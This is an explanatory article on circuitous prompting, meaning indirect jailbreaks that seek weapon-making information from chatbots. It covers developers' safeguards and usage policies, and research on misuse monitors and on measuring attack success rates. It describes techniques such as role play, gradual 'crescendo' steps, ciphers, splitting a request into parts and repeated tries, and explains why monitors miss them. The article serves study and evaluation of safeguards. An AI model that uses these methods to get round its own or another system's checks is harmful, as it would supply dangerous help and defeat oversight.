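# Circuitous prompting and chatbot safeguards on weapon-making information

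## What is circuitous prompting, and what are chatbots meant to refuse?

Circuitous prompting means asking a chatbot indirectly for information that it would refuse to give if asked directly. The user reframes or rewords the request, or divides it into parts. The phrase is a description rather than an established term, and most researchers and journalists use the broader term "jailbreaks". The practice matters most when the information could help someone make a weapon. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok forbid using their chatbots for this purpose and train their models to decline dangerous requests, but the training does not always work.

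### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which WXXI News, in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), compared to the knobs and dials of a machine. The developer sets these numbers by running the program on an enormous quantity of text and adjusting them until its predictions improve. Much of that text comes from the public internet, and it includes chemistry, engineering and military history. After this stage alone, a model does not consistently refuse any kind of request.

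Refusal training comes afterwards and teaches a model which requests to decline. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate alternative answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model's weights so that answers like the preferred ones become more probable. If the raters prefer a polite refusal to a recipe for explosives, refusals of that kind become more probable. Many developers state that they use the method partly to keep their models within their own rules for users, according to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a survey of those rules. Meta, for instance, listed "illicit and criminal activities", including terrorism, as a risk that this training should reduce in its Llama 2 model. Another passage quoted in the survey describes a model fine-tuned to refuse "direct requests for illicit advice", which are the easy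 case. Refusal training changes what the model tends to answer but leaves most of what it learned earlier in place.

A commercial chatbot has further layers of safeguards around the model. A safeguard is any measure against misuse, from trained refusals to account suspensions. One layer consists of classifiers, separate models that check requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, "real-time safeguards" may block or limit certain outputs, but running into a block does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. This caveat is sensible because a classifier judges text with only limited evidence of who wrote it or why.

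A classifier may have to classify a single message within seconds, but account monitoring lets a company review a user's conduct over many conversations and act later. Anthropic reserves the right to warn users or to slow, limit or end their access. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it revokes access when it detects someone apparently trying to plan or carry out violence. Google says on its help page for the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it combines automated systems with human review and looks for attempts to get round its safety protections, among other things.

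The *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress, lists much the same defences: human feedback, filtering of users' instructions, and a separate AI system to detect attacks. It also reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and others have found that nobody can fully secure any AI system.

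The outer layers also depend on the company running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run or alter the model at home. The developer cannot see what people ask it, and users can change the weights so that the model stops refusing. WXXI News reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face, a site that hosts such models, listed over 6,000 that people had altered with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. A person with one of these models does not need circuitous prompting. WXXI also reported, citing the International AI Safety Report, that the capabilities of open-weight models were less than a year behind those of the best closed models.

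### Circuitous prompting and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. Journalists use the word similarly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* describes it as bypassing built-in safety filters. Circuitous prompting is a kind of jailbreak that makes the request indirectly, in ordinary language.

GAO comes closest to describing circuitous prompting when it writes of attackers "disguising malicious instructions as harmless inputs". Two of its examples fit well. In role play, the user asks the system to play a character who would naturally give the forbidden answer. In what GAO calls "crescendo", the user moves towards the harmful content in small steps, none of which looks alarming alone. Posing the request as a poem, which WXXI News mentions, also fits.

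The wider term "jailbreak" also covers methods that are not roundabout in this sense. Some jailbreaks simply tell the model to ignore its safeguards. Others put the request into a code or cipher. *A Weak First Lock*, from Homeland Security News Wire, lists this technique alongside role play, disguised purpose and gradual steps. In automated attacks, two or more AI systems rephrase a harmful request and judge the results until a version gets through. The line between these methods and roundabout prompting is not sharp, since an automated search may well end in a sentence that a person could have written. Many published tests count jailbreaks of all sorts together, so their figures don't measure what an ordinary person could do by rephrasing a question.

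The narrower idea is also worth keeping separate because a message in cipher looks odd on its face and few people have an innocent reason to send one, whereas novelists routinely send questions set inside a story. Much of the information at issue is dual-use, meaning it has both lawful and harmful uses, and the same words may come from a student, a safety officer or an attacker. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at Georgetown University whom TechRepublic quotes from an NBC News investigation, gave the example of a student writing a term paper on how viruses spread in a subway car. She considers it extremely difficult to build a chatbot that can always tell that student from a terrorist. Someone who rewords an honest question after a needless refusal also outwardly does the same thing as an attacker. The term therefore describes a way of asking, whatever the asker's purpose.

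### Kinds of weapon information

"Information about making weapons" covers subjects that differ a good deal in how much harm could result and how much information is already public.

Firearms are the most familiar case. The concern is guns that are themselves illegal or that police cannot trace, such as those with prohibited conversions, no serial numbers or 3D-printed parts. One such gun can kill many people, though the shooter has to be within range of each of them. Much about how firearms work is public because lawful owners, gunsmiths and hobbyists write about it. Which work on firearms is legal varies by jurisdiction, and a chatbot often cannot determine whether a question concerns legal work.

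Explosives can kill more people at once, and the person who uses them need not be present. Information about them is also openly published for mining, demolition and chemistry teaching, though this does not show that a beginner could use it. The accuracy of instructions matters because correct ones could help someone build a working explosive, and also because a mistake may injure the person following them before it harms anyone else.

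Chemical agents can be even more lethal, but the harm depends heavily on the substance, the quantity and the setting. General facts about the best-known agents appear in textbooks and arms-control treaties. Turning those facts into a usable weapon requires controlled materials and dangerous work.

Biological agents could cause the most harm, because an infection that passes from person to person can spread far beyond those first exposed. Much of the underlying science is public because medicine depends on it, but skill has been scarce. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, told NBC News that lack of access to top experts had historically been "a major blocker" for groups that wanted such weapons, and that leading models are now widening access to rare expertise, as TechRepublic reported. His second claim, about what chatbots add, needs separate evidence.

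Because of these differences, two answers can count as the same kind of failure in a test but have very different consequences. An answer that repeats what hobbyists have long discussed openly may add little to a web search. One that clears up a point for which a would-be bioweapon maker would otherwise have needed a specialist could add a lot, even if it looks no more alarming. Anthropic made a similar point about the US government's covert test of four chatbots, questioning whether the test showed any advantage over ordinary internet searches, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*.

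### Making a weapon and planning an attack

Making a weapon covers how to produce or alter a device or an agent. Planning covers where and when to use it, how to get there and how to avoid notice. Buying the weapon or its parts falls somewhere between the two.

Information about making weapons and information about planning attacks call for different safeguards. Information about making weapons is technical, which gives a classifier something to recognise. Planning draws mostly on everyday facts, such as maps, timetables and the dates of public events, which are harmless until someone uses them to plan violence. A filter that checks single messages will miss much of that, so the system has to rely on what it can infer from the whole conversation or from the account over time. A chatbot could in principle guard one kind of information well and the other badly.

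Many tests and complaints still mix weapon-making with attack planning. In GAO's covert test in spring 2026, the chatbots' output ranged from help with building explosives to suggested locations and timing, as FedScoop reported in *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Mixing the two is a fair way to study attacks, which need both, but it is less useful to a reader interested only in weapon-making, because either part may make a plan "viable". In letters to the companies in December 2026, prosecutors likewise gave making guns with 3D printers as an example of help with "planning attacks", as quoted in ABC News's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

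### What the developers forbid

Every large developer publishes a usage policy, and the policies treat weapons in very different degrees of detail.

Anthropic's policy is the longest on the subject. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times in *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*. Under a separate heading, it forbids users to develop, produce, modify, design or test weapons and explosives, to acquire or sell weapons illegally, or to get around licensing and export controls. Separate clauses cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and any change to a biological or chemical agent that would make it more harmful or harder to detect. Business Today noted in *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* that the revision also added explicit wording on guidance and control software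 and on arming drones. Violence and attacks on infrastructure come under other headings, so this policy, at least, roughly separates making weapons from carrying out attacks.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE". CBRNE stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive. Separate lines prohibit terrorism and violence, and illicit activities, goods and services.

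Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits content that facilitates violence or violent extremism, and instructions for making or obtaining illegal or regulated substances and goods. It does not mention weapons by name, but many would count as illegal or regulated goods. Google allows exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. A 2024 version of its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* is more specific and lists "guides for building weapons" among the things that Gemini, Google's own chatbot, should not produce.

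The press calls the company that makes Grok xAI or SpaceXAI, but the company's own policy uses the name SpaceXSI. The only weapons that SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective from 14 August, names are bioweapons, chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction. An illegal gun or a small bomb would have to fall under its general bans on illegal activity and on critically harming human life.

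None of these policies contains the word "firearms". Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, a coalition of state and local prosecutors in the United States, made that complaint about OpenAI in the letters of 3 December 2026. The 21 prosecutors who signed them called the ban on "weapons development, procurement, or use" vague and asked the companies for stronger protections. However, the ban continues with "including conventional weapons", which on any ordinary reading covers guns. The words ABC News quotes from the letters stop just before that phrase. The complaint about the missing word would also apply to Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI.

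The vague wording may also forbid too much, a problem the prosecutors did not mention. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid developing weapons without limiting the ban to illegal ones, so on a strict reading it covers a licensed gunsmith's design work as well as an unlicensed conversion. A policy that named firearms could specify which questions about them are acceptable, and would give users and outside auditors a definite standard to check against. It is less clear that such a policy would change any answers, because the published policy is a rule for users, while the model's behaviour comes from its training and the classifiers around it. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about illegal gun conversions without mentioning firearms in its policy, or mention them and train the model badly, so only tests can show whether a model refuses such questions.

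All four companies also prohibit attempts to get round the safeguards, so a user who obtains weapon instructions by circuitous prompting breaks two rules. The ban on getting round safeguards also applies to researchers. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", Anthropic requires prior authorisation for jailbreaking, and SpaceXSI exempts only members of an official testing team and people with its written consent. An outsider who tests a chatbot's refusals without permission risks losing their account.

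## Why can a reworded request get an answer when a plain one is refused?

A plain request for harmful help usually shows what the user wants it for. Rewording can remove that evidence while the information requested stays the same, so the chatbot has to guess the purpose. For example, a driver whose car was stolen and a car thief may both ask how thieves choose which cars to take, and an answer that helps the driver also helps the thief. A police officer who heard the question at a public meeting could look at the person, ask where they live and remember them afterwards. A chatbot has little evidence of purpose except what the user writes.

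Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that safety systems cannot check who is asking or why, so they make some arbitrary choices, refusing legitimate queries and allowing harmful ones. Wybitul proposes that providers verify users and give dual-use answers only to those who pass. This would add evidence from outside the conversation, but the proposal is still only high-level, and someone who really works in a laboratory can still mean harm. GAO similarly explained misuse in its 2025 overview, writing that generative AI "cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious instructions".

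Anyone can type that they are a nurse or a teacher, so the claim is weak evidence of a harmless purpose. An admission of a harmful purpose is much stronger evidence, because honest users have hardly any reason to make one. A safeguard can act on admissions with some confidence, but a careful attacker won't make any.

### OpenAI's rule on intent

In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, a published account of how its models should behave, OpenAI says a model should refuse users who reveal an illicit purpose, even if it would have given them the same facts in another setting. OpenAI's reason is that helping would implicitly endorse the behaviour. If the intent is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, the model should typically assume good intentions and comply. It should never ask users to clarify their intent to decide whether to refuse, probably in part because asking would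 annoy honest users and show dishonest ones what to say. FedScoop reported that OpenAI restated the main rule in November 2026 in its response to GAO's covert test.

Under this rule, the model refuses a thief who announces a plan but may give one who keeps quiet the same answer as the driver. The model is following the rule when it answers the quiet thief, not malfunctioning. In effect, some dishonest users get ordinary information so that the model need not treat everyone else as a suspect.

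That trade makes sense only if the information is fairly harmless. OpenAI separately restricts hazardous information, and it allows no "good cause" exception to its policies on restricted and sensitive content, even for research that looks legitimate. A model that followed the whole document perfectly would ignore the stated purpose of a request for the most dangerous details and consider it for most other requests. In practice, the model has to distinguish between these two kinds of detail, and technical subjects shade from one into the other. OpenAI also acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

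### The broad classes of reframing

Official reports, developers' documents and academic papers describe four broad ways to reframe a request. A user can claim a legitimate purpose; *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives coursework and security research as examples. A user can also set the request in a story or ask the chatbot to play a role, divide the request into parts that each look innocuous, or change its form, for instance by presenting it as text to translate.

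Honest people do all of these things every day, so a safeguard that treated the framing alone as a sign of bad intent would mostly flag honest people.

OpenAI avoids some of the guesswork when a request only changes the form of a text. Its models may translate, summarise or reformat restricted or sensitive text that the user supplies, but they may not add new disallowed material, fill in missing parts or correct instructions meant for harmful activities. OpenAI reasons that a user who already has the text gains very little from a translation. This rule depends on where the information came from, which the model can check by comparing its answer with the user's text. It can't do a similar check for a claimed purpose or a fictional scene, because nothing in the conversation can confirm what the user will do with the answer.

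### Judging the request or judging the answer

The way developers train refusals can make a model more sensitive to wording than the written rules require. Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models to comply fully with a request if it was safe and refuse if it was unsafe. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI report that this approach is effective against openly malicious requests but brittle when users conceal their intent, because the training focuses on when to refuse and neglects what an unsafe answer would contain. In their example, two requests sought the same technical details, but OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded one and refused the one that sounded more malicious.

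Measuring how common the problem is takes more than one pair of requests. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of requests. Each set covers a single task and has a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous one. A model passes a set only if it gives safe answers to all three main versions.

This measure picks up inconsistency that an average can hide. Suppose a model gives 30 unsafe answers to the 300 requests in 100 sets, so that 90% of its answers are safe. It passes 90 sets if all 30 failures fall in ten sets, but only 70 if they fall in thirty different sets. In the study, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 passed more sets. Small changes in the wording of ambiguous requests could also change a model's answer from safe to unsafe.

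Physical harm and weapons were among the subjects that models handled most consistently, while hazardous substances, including toxic chemicals and biological agents, were among those they handled least consistently. Language models wrote the requests and graded the answers. Four people checked the requests and found nearly all of them valid, so the main uncertainty is in the grading.

OpenAI's remedy was to shift attention from the request to the answer. In its method, which Yuan and colleagues call safe-completion training, a grading system scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and the training rewards the product of the two. A maximally helpful, detailed answer that seriously breaks the policy scores 1 × 0 = 0. A curt refusal is safe but of little use, so it might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. An overview that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so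 the training favours it. (The 0.1 and 0.6 are illustrative.) The model no longer has to determine the user's purpose before responding, because an overview that is useful to the driver should be of very little use to the thief.

Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking's answers to ambiguous requests were safe 9 percentage points more often. The two models differ in many other ways, but the researchers also trained two models that differed only in the safety method, and the new method again did better on ambiguous requests. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, though human reviewers working without its policy broadly agreed with the automatic grades.

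Wording still matters under the new method, because the model should refuse a user who states a clear intent to harm, even if the policy would otherwise permit the answer. There is also some disagreement about how safe overviews are. Uppaal and colleagues found that high-level answers to ambiguous requests had a high rate of unsafe content, because an abstract answer can still expose a mechanism or a weak point. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and addressed that task concretely were much less likely to be unsafe. OpenAI's training rewards such alternatives as well as overviews, so the finding is more a reason to avoid relying on vague answers than an objection to the whole method.

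Checking answers also leaves a gap that better grading of each one cannot close, because a series of individually harmless answers may add up to something harmful.

### Requests divided into parts

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines this kind of misuse as a user splitting a harmful goal into several requests that accomplish it together but not individually.

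A quiz game shows why circuitous prompting is hard to catch. Suppose a quiz bot has picked a secret city from a list of 64. It may not reveal the city, but it may answer yes-or-no questions. A player asks whether the city is in Europe, then whether it has a port, and so on, and each answer happens to rule out half of the remaining cities. The first answer leaves 32 cities, and the sixth leaves only the secret one, even though the bot never named it.

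The game could also have a checker that blocks any hint that would leave fewer than ten cities. If the checker looks at each hint alone, all six pass, because any one of them by itself would leave 32 of the 64 cities. A checker that keeps a running count would block the third hint, which would leave only eight, for every player, including those who were playing fairly and just wanted another clue.

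A running count includes only the hints in the checker's records. If the checker starts afresh with each conversation, the count goes back to 64 when a player returns the next day, even if the bot has the same secret city. A checker with the account's history would continue from where the player stopped, but it would still miss two friends who each got some of the hints and then shared them.

Each of a chatbot's safeguards works with limited information. A classifier that checks messages one by one has only the latest request or answer. The model itself, like a classifier that reads whole conversations, can also use the rest of the conversation, or as much of it as it can process. Account monitoring adds the user's earlier conversations and facts about the account. For example, the maker of Grok told GAO that it moderates accounts differently and that the paid US accounts in the covert test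 had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones, according to FedScoop. A payment record may help identify a user, but it is weak evidence of the user's intent. No safeguard has access to what people read elsewhere or do after they close the chat. Anthropic told GAO that it combines several protections because it assumes any single one can fail.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that judging a user's history detects requests split across several prompts better than judging each prompt alone, though imperfectly.

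Real monitoring is also harder than checking the quiz, where the checker has the secret and can calculate exactly how much each hint reveals. Nobody can list every harmful goal in advance. Pramod and colleagues conclude that any written safety specification is incomplete and that benchmark results probably overestimate real-world safety, because attackers can try things the benchmark's designers did not think of.

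A monitor also has to warn at the right time. A warning at the first innocent question disrupts honest work, but after the last answer the user already has the information. Pramod and colleagues measured this timing with AI agents, which are models that also act through tools such as email. Their benchmark includes 582 conversations in which a user pursues a harmful goal in parts, usually about seven, and 583 benign ones. They credited a monitor only if its first warning came between when the agent first committed to something harmful and when the goal was completed.

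The proposed monitors did well when they only had to judge whether a conversation was harmful, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the warning also had to come at the right time, every monitor did poorly on divided requests. The timing problem may well be worse for a chatbot that only supplies information, because it is harder to tell when a set of answers becomes dangerous than when an agent takes an action.

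### The base-rate problem

Even if a developer builds a very accurate detector, nearly all of its warnings may be false, because malicious requests are so rare.

Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. On average, it will flag 9.9 malicious requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so only about one in 500 flags will be correct. These numbers are illustrative, but the same thing happens whenever legitimate requests vastly outnumber malicious ones.

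In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *c* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Catching more malicious requests would barely raise the share of flags that are right, because a detector that caught all 10 would still raise about 5,000 false alarms. Reducing false alarms matters far more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of legitimate requests, a tenth as many, about 2% of its flags would be right. For half to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one legitimate request in 100,000.

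The other way to improve the result is to apply the detector where malicious requests are more common. If an earlier check had narrowed the million requests to 1,000 that still included all 10 malicious ones, the same detector would raise about 5 false alarms, and two-thirds of its flags would be right. This is a good reason to use safeguards in sequence, with a quick check on every request and a more careful one on those it flags. The gain is smaller if both checks make the same mistakes. The vocabulary in a toxicologist's question, for example, may trigger both a quick classifier and a slower one.

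A detector can look much better on a test set than it would in use, because researchers need plenty of harmful examples to study. Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in the real world but common in a benchmark. On their 582 harmful and 583 benign conversations, more than 99% of the flags raised by the detector in the example would be correct. For this reason, they avoid one common accuracy measure and instead report how much misuse a monitor catches when it may flag no more than 10% of benign conversations. That limit is fair for comparing monitors but would be impractical for a public chatbot, since 10% of the legitimate requests in the example is about 100,000. They also observe that a company can stop or review only a small fraction of its benign traffic. OpenAI describes systems with hundreds of millions of users, so even a small fraction would affect many people.

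Weaker evidence can justify withholding an answer than suspending an account, because a false alarm does less harm. An honest user who is refused one answer can ask again or look elsewhere. If the system suspends accounts instead, the developer in the example would shut out about 500 honest users for each malicious one, assuming that each flag concerned a different person. Human reviewers could tell them apart, but at five minutes a flag, 5,000 flags would take more than 400 hours.

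Circuitous prompting makes these numbers worse. A detector typically gives each request a score and flags those above a threshold. A plainly malicious request scores well above most honest ones, but a reworded version may score no higher than a question from a novelist or student. To catch it, the developer has to lower the threshold, which also flags more honest requests. If this raised the share of wrongly flagged requests from 0.5% to 2%, the detector would raise about 20,000 false alarms in search of the same 10 malicious requests. Refusing any of those wrongly flagged requests would be an over-refusal, the field's term for refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one.

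## How are safeguards tested, and what does a success rate mean?

Making a classifier stricter stops more misuse but also causes more over-refusals, so a developer needs to know how much misuse the stricter setting stops. Testers usually report one percentage, the attack success rate. The same set of chatbot answers can give a rate close to 0% or close to 100%, depending on how testers count successes.

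### Benchmarks, red teams, paid challenges and covert tests

An automated benchmark sends a fixed set of harmful requests to a model and has a program grade the answers. It is cheap to run, and testers can repeat it on many models. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes one for jailbreaks. The benchmark grades a model's safety first without any attack and then under publicly known jailbreaks. MLCommons calls the difference the "Resilience Gap". All 39 models it tested scored lower under attack. The current version, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, is a draft and doesn't name the systems, so the results can't help anyone choose between chatbots.

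Benchmarks of known attacks can make a safeguard look better than it is. GAO noted in October 2024 that test sets can leak into a model's training data. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Leaderboard* that developers also patch widely circulated attacks. Their benchmark, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, avoids this by adapting 67 common techniques and automatically combining them into new attacks. It still leaves out attacks that change in response to the model's answers, as a persistent person's would.

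Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail so that developers can fix it. Expert red teams adapt their attacks, and developers often help them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests telling the team exactly how the safeguards work, or even loosening them, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than the team can. It also recommends keeping the testers separate from the safeguards' builders, who may share the same blind spots. Such tests can find weaknesses that nobody had listed. Their results deliberately err toward overstating what any one attacker could do, since that attacker would not have the same help.

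In a paid challenge, a developer offers money to people who can get past its safeguards. This brings in more people and ideas than a small team has, but participants aim for whatever earns the payment. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a challenge in which Anthropic paid as soon as someone obtained half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. Participants therefore had little reason to look for stronger attacks, and the results may hide some of the danger. The successful participants also seemed to exploit weaknesses in the grading more than in the safeguards. Fooling a grader doesn't help a real attacker, so those successes probably overstate the danger.

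In a covert test, an outsider poses as an ordinary customer. Of these methods, only this one tests the whole service as customers use it, including account monitoring, without the company knowing. GAO's test in spring 2026 was covert. However, an outsider can't see why something happened. Two of the companies removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether a safeguard or an error was responsible, according to IBTimes UK. Covert tests also tend to be small. GAO ran one per chatbot, FedScoop reported, and it agreed with Anthropic that this was too few for statistical significance or for comparing the companies, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). One success proves that a failure is possible but is little evidence of how often it would happen.

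Since each method misses something, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, recommends combining several, with outside parties either gathering the evidence or checking it. Under this guidance, the developer should state before any test what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. It then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence about them, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all of this is enough. The first step matters most for interpreting a success rate, because without it nobody can say whether 5% is a pass or a fail.

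### What the rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of test attempts that a grader counts as obtaining content the model is meant to refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that an "attempt" usually means a whole request, however many times the testers tried it. Suppose testers make 100 requests ten times each, and the model gives the content in 20 of its 1,000 answers, each time to a different request. The rate is 2% per answer but 20% per request, and a report could give either figure.

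The choice of requests also affects the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, in which models were counted as failing on between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so answering them raised the rate even though no safeguard had failed. Repeated requests can also distort the rate. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular test set, ask for bomb-making instructions, which gives that subject far more weight than the rest.

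Good test requests about weapons are especially hard to write because much of the information is dual-use. Timm and colleagues wanted technical requests with little or no legitimate use, and had two specialists rate each of 180 requests. The specialists partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures are often used in education and industry. Leaving out ambiguous requests makes grading easier, but circuitous prompting often works by making a request ambiguous, so a test set without them may miss part of the problem.

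Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that publishing the answers would not be dangerous. A high success rate on their test therefore shows that a model is willing to answer, but it doesn't measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the chatbot than with other sources.

### Who grades the answers

People can grade answers carefully, but paying them to grade thousands is expensive. Early studies therefore often used a program that looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted every answer without one as a success, including answers that rambled, changed the subject or repeated the question.

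Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers from 0 (no use to an attacker) to 1 (fully successful), then compared the middle rating for each answer with the scores of automatic graders. A grader that looked for refusal phrases scored answers 0.48 too high on average. Four other earlier graders scored 0.15 to 0.35 too high, and one, a general moderation filter, scored too low. The researchers also found that jailbreaks that got past a model's refusal training tended to make the model less capable, which was a reason for the empty answers. One earlier paper had claimed a 43% success rate for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce it, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

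Their own grader, StrongREJECT, uses a language model to judge whether the answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. The last two ratings run from 1 to 5 and are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0. A non-refusal rated 4 for specific and 3 for convincing scores 0.625, the average of the converted ratings, 0.75 and 0.5. This method's scores averaged about 0.01 higher than the human ratings, partly because errors in the two directions cancelled out. Ignoring direction, its average error was about 0.08, compared with 0.58 for looking for refusal phrases.

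Most newer graders also break the judgement into parts. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders on two sets of answers that people had labelled. The most accurate, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 92% of one set and 95% of the other. StrongREJECT came second, at about 90% and 93%. The answers were all in English and came from older models. JADES's developers had also built one of the sets, though JADES was the most accurate on the other as well.

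A grader can produce a roughly correct success rate while getting many individual answers wrong. In the set that contained no outright refusals, people counted 73 of 330 answers as successes, or 22%. Mu's figures for a grader called JailbreakBench imply that it counted about 85, or 26%. But about 30 of those 85 were false, and it missed about 18 real successes. Anyone who used its verdicts to decide which safeguard failures to fix would waste a lot of effort.

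The measured success rate still depends heavily on the grader. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight kinds of attack on three small models and graded the results in three ways. The average success rate was 68% when they looked for refusal phrases, 20% with a trained classifier and 27% with a language model that followed StrongREJECT's criteria. For translation attacks, the three rates were 96%, 63% and 3%. They read 50 of those answers from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. They did not check their graders against human labels, so the study is stronger evidence that graders disagree than of which one was right.

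Many current tests combine several graders. MLCommons uses a tuned group of evaluation models. Timm and colleagues count an attack as successful only if three automatic graders agree that the answer complies, addresses the original request, and contains enough of the harmful content on a prepared list. On 600 human-labelled cases, this system counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

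Even a low error rate can swamp the result when a safeguard works well. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the grader catches and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the rate it reports will average

*ta* + *f*(1 − *a*).

Suppose attacks on a strong chatbot actually succeed 0.1% of the time. With the error rates that Timm and colleagues measured, the reported rate would be about 2.4%, and only about one in 30 of the reported successes would be real. Because of this base-rate problem, people should read the reported successes before anyone relies on a low rate.

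Grading errors can also make two equally safe chatbots appear to differ. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on both chatbots succeed half the time, and the grader correctly judges 80% of the answers from each. Most of the grader's errors on one chatbot count failed attacks as successes, which raises the reported success rate to 60%, while most of its errors on the other count successful attacks as failures, which lowers the rate to 46%.

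None of these graders establishes that an answer is correct. A convincing answer may be wrong, and a language model grading it may miss the error. The people who labelled the 600 cases for Timm and colleagues were not weapons specialists either. They required an answer to be specific and consistent enough for a specialist to check, but did not require anyone to check it. A success in most of these tests therefore means the answer looks like the refused content.

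### One try or many

Someone who gets a refusal can ask again, and chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request may get a different answer. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Hence

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 300 tries |
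|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A chatbot that fails on 1% of tries looks safe in a test that makes each request once, but a user who tries 300 times will probably get through. That many tries is plausible, since GAO submitted more than 300 prompts to one company, according to FedScoop, although those prompts were not all tries at the same request.

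Nguyen and colleagues tested repetition on Llama 2 7B, a small and now old model. In their main test, none of 50 plainly worded harmful requests succeeded under any of the three grading methods. They then sent each request 100 times, unchanged, and the grader using StrongREJECT's criteria counted at least one success for half of the requests. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, so the true share is uncertain.

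Repeated tries also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly marks 2.3% of useless answers as successes, and its mistakes are independent, it will find at least one "success" among 100 useless answers about 90% of the time. A test that allows many tries therefore needs a much more accurate grader than one that allows a single try.

Comparisons of success rates are misleading when one attack gets more tries than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another and concluded that the first was more effective. The study had counted the best of 392 answers for the first attack but a single answer for the second. With 392 tries, an attack that worked only 1% of the time would score 98%. The researchers liken the study's comparison to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival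 on an old one.

### When tries are not independent

Putting an average success rate into the formula gives too high a figure whenever some requests are easier than others. An average of 1% per try could mean that every request has a 1% chance, so about 95% of them succeed within 300 tries. It could also mean that the model always answers one request in 100 and never answers the rest, so 300 tries per request succeed on no more requests than a single try would. Testers can avoid this error by estimating the chance for each request separately, but that takes many more tries.

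Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of chances of success that vary between requests in an experiment with two Llama 2 models. As they raised the randomness of the answers, the average success rate on one try stayed at around 20% except at the highest settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose, because more requests had moved from almost no chance of success to a small one.

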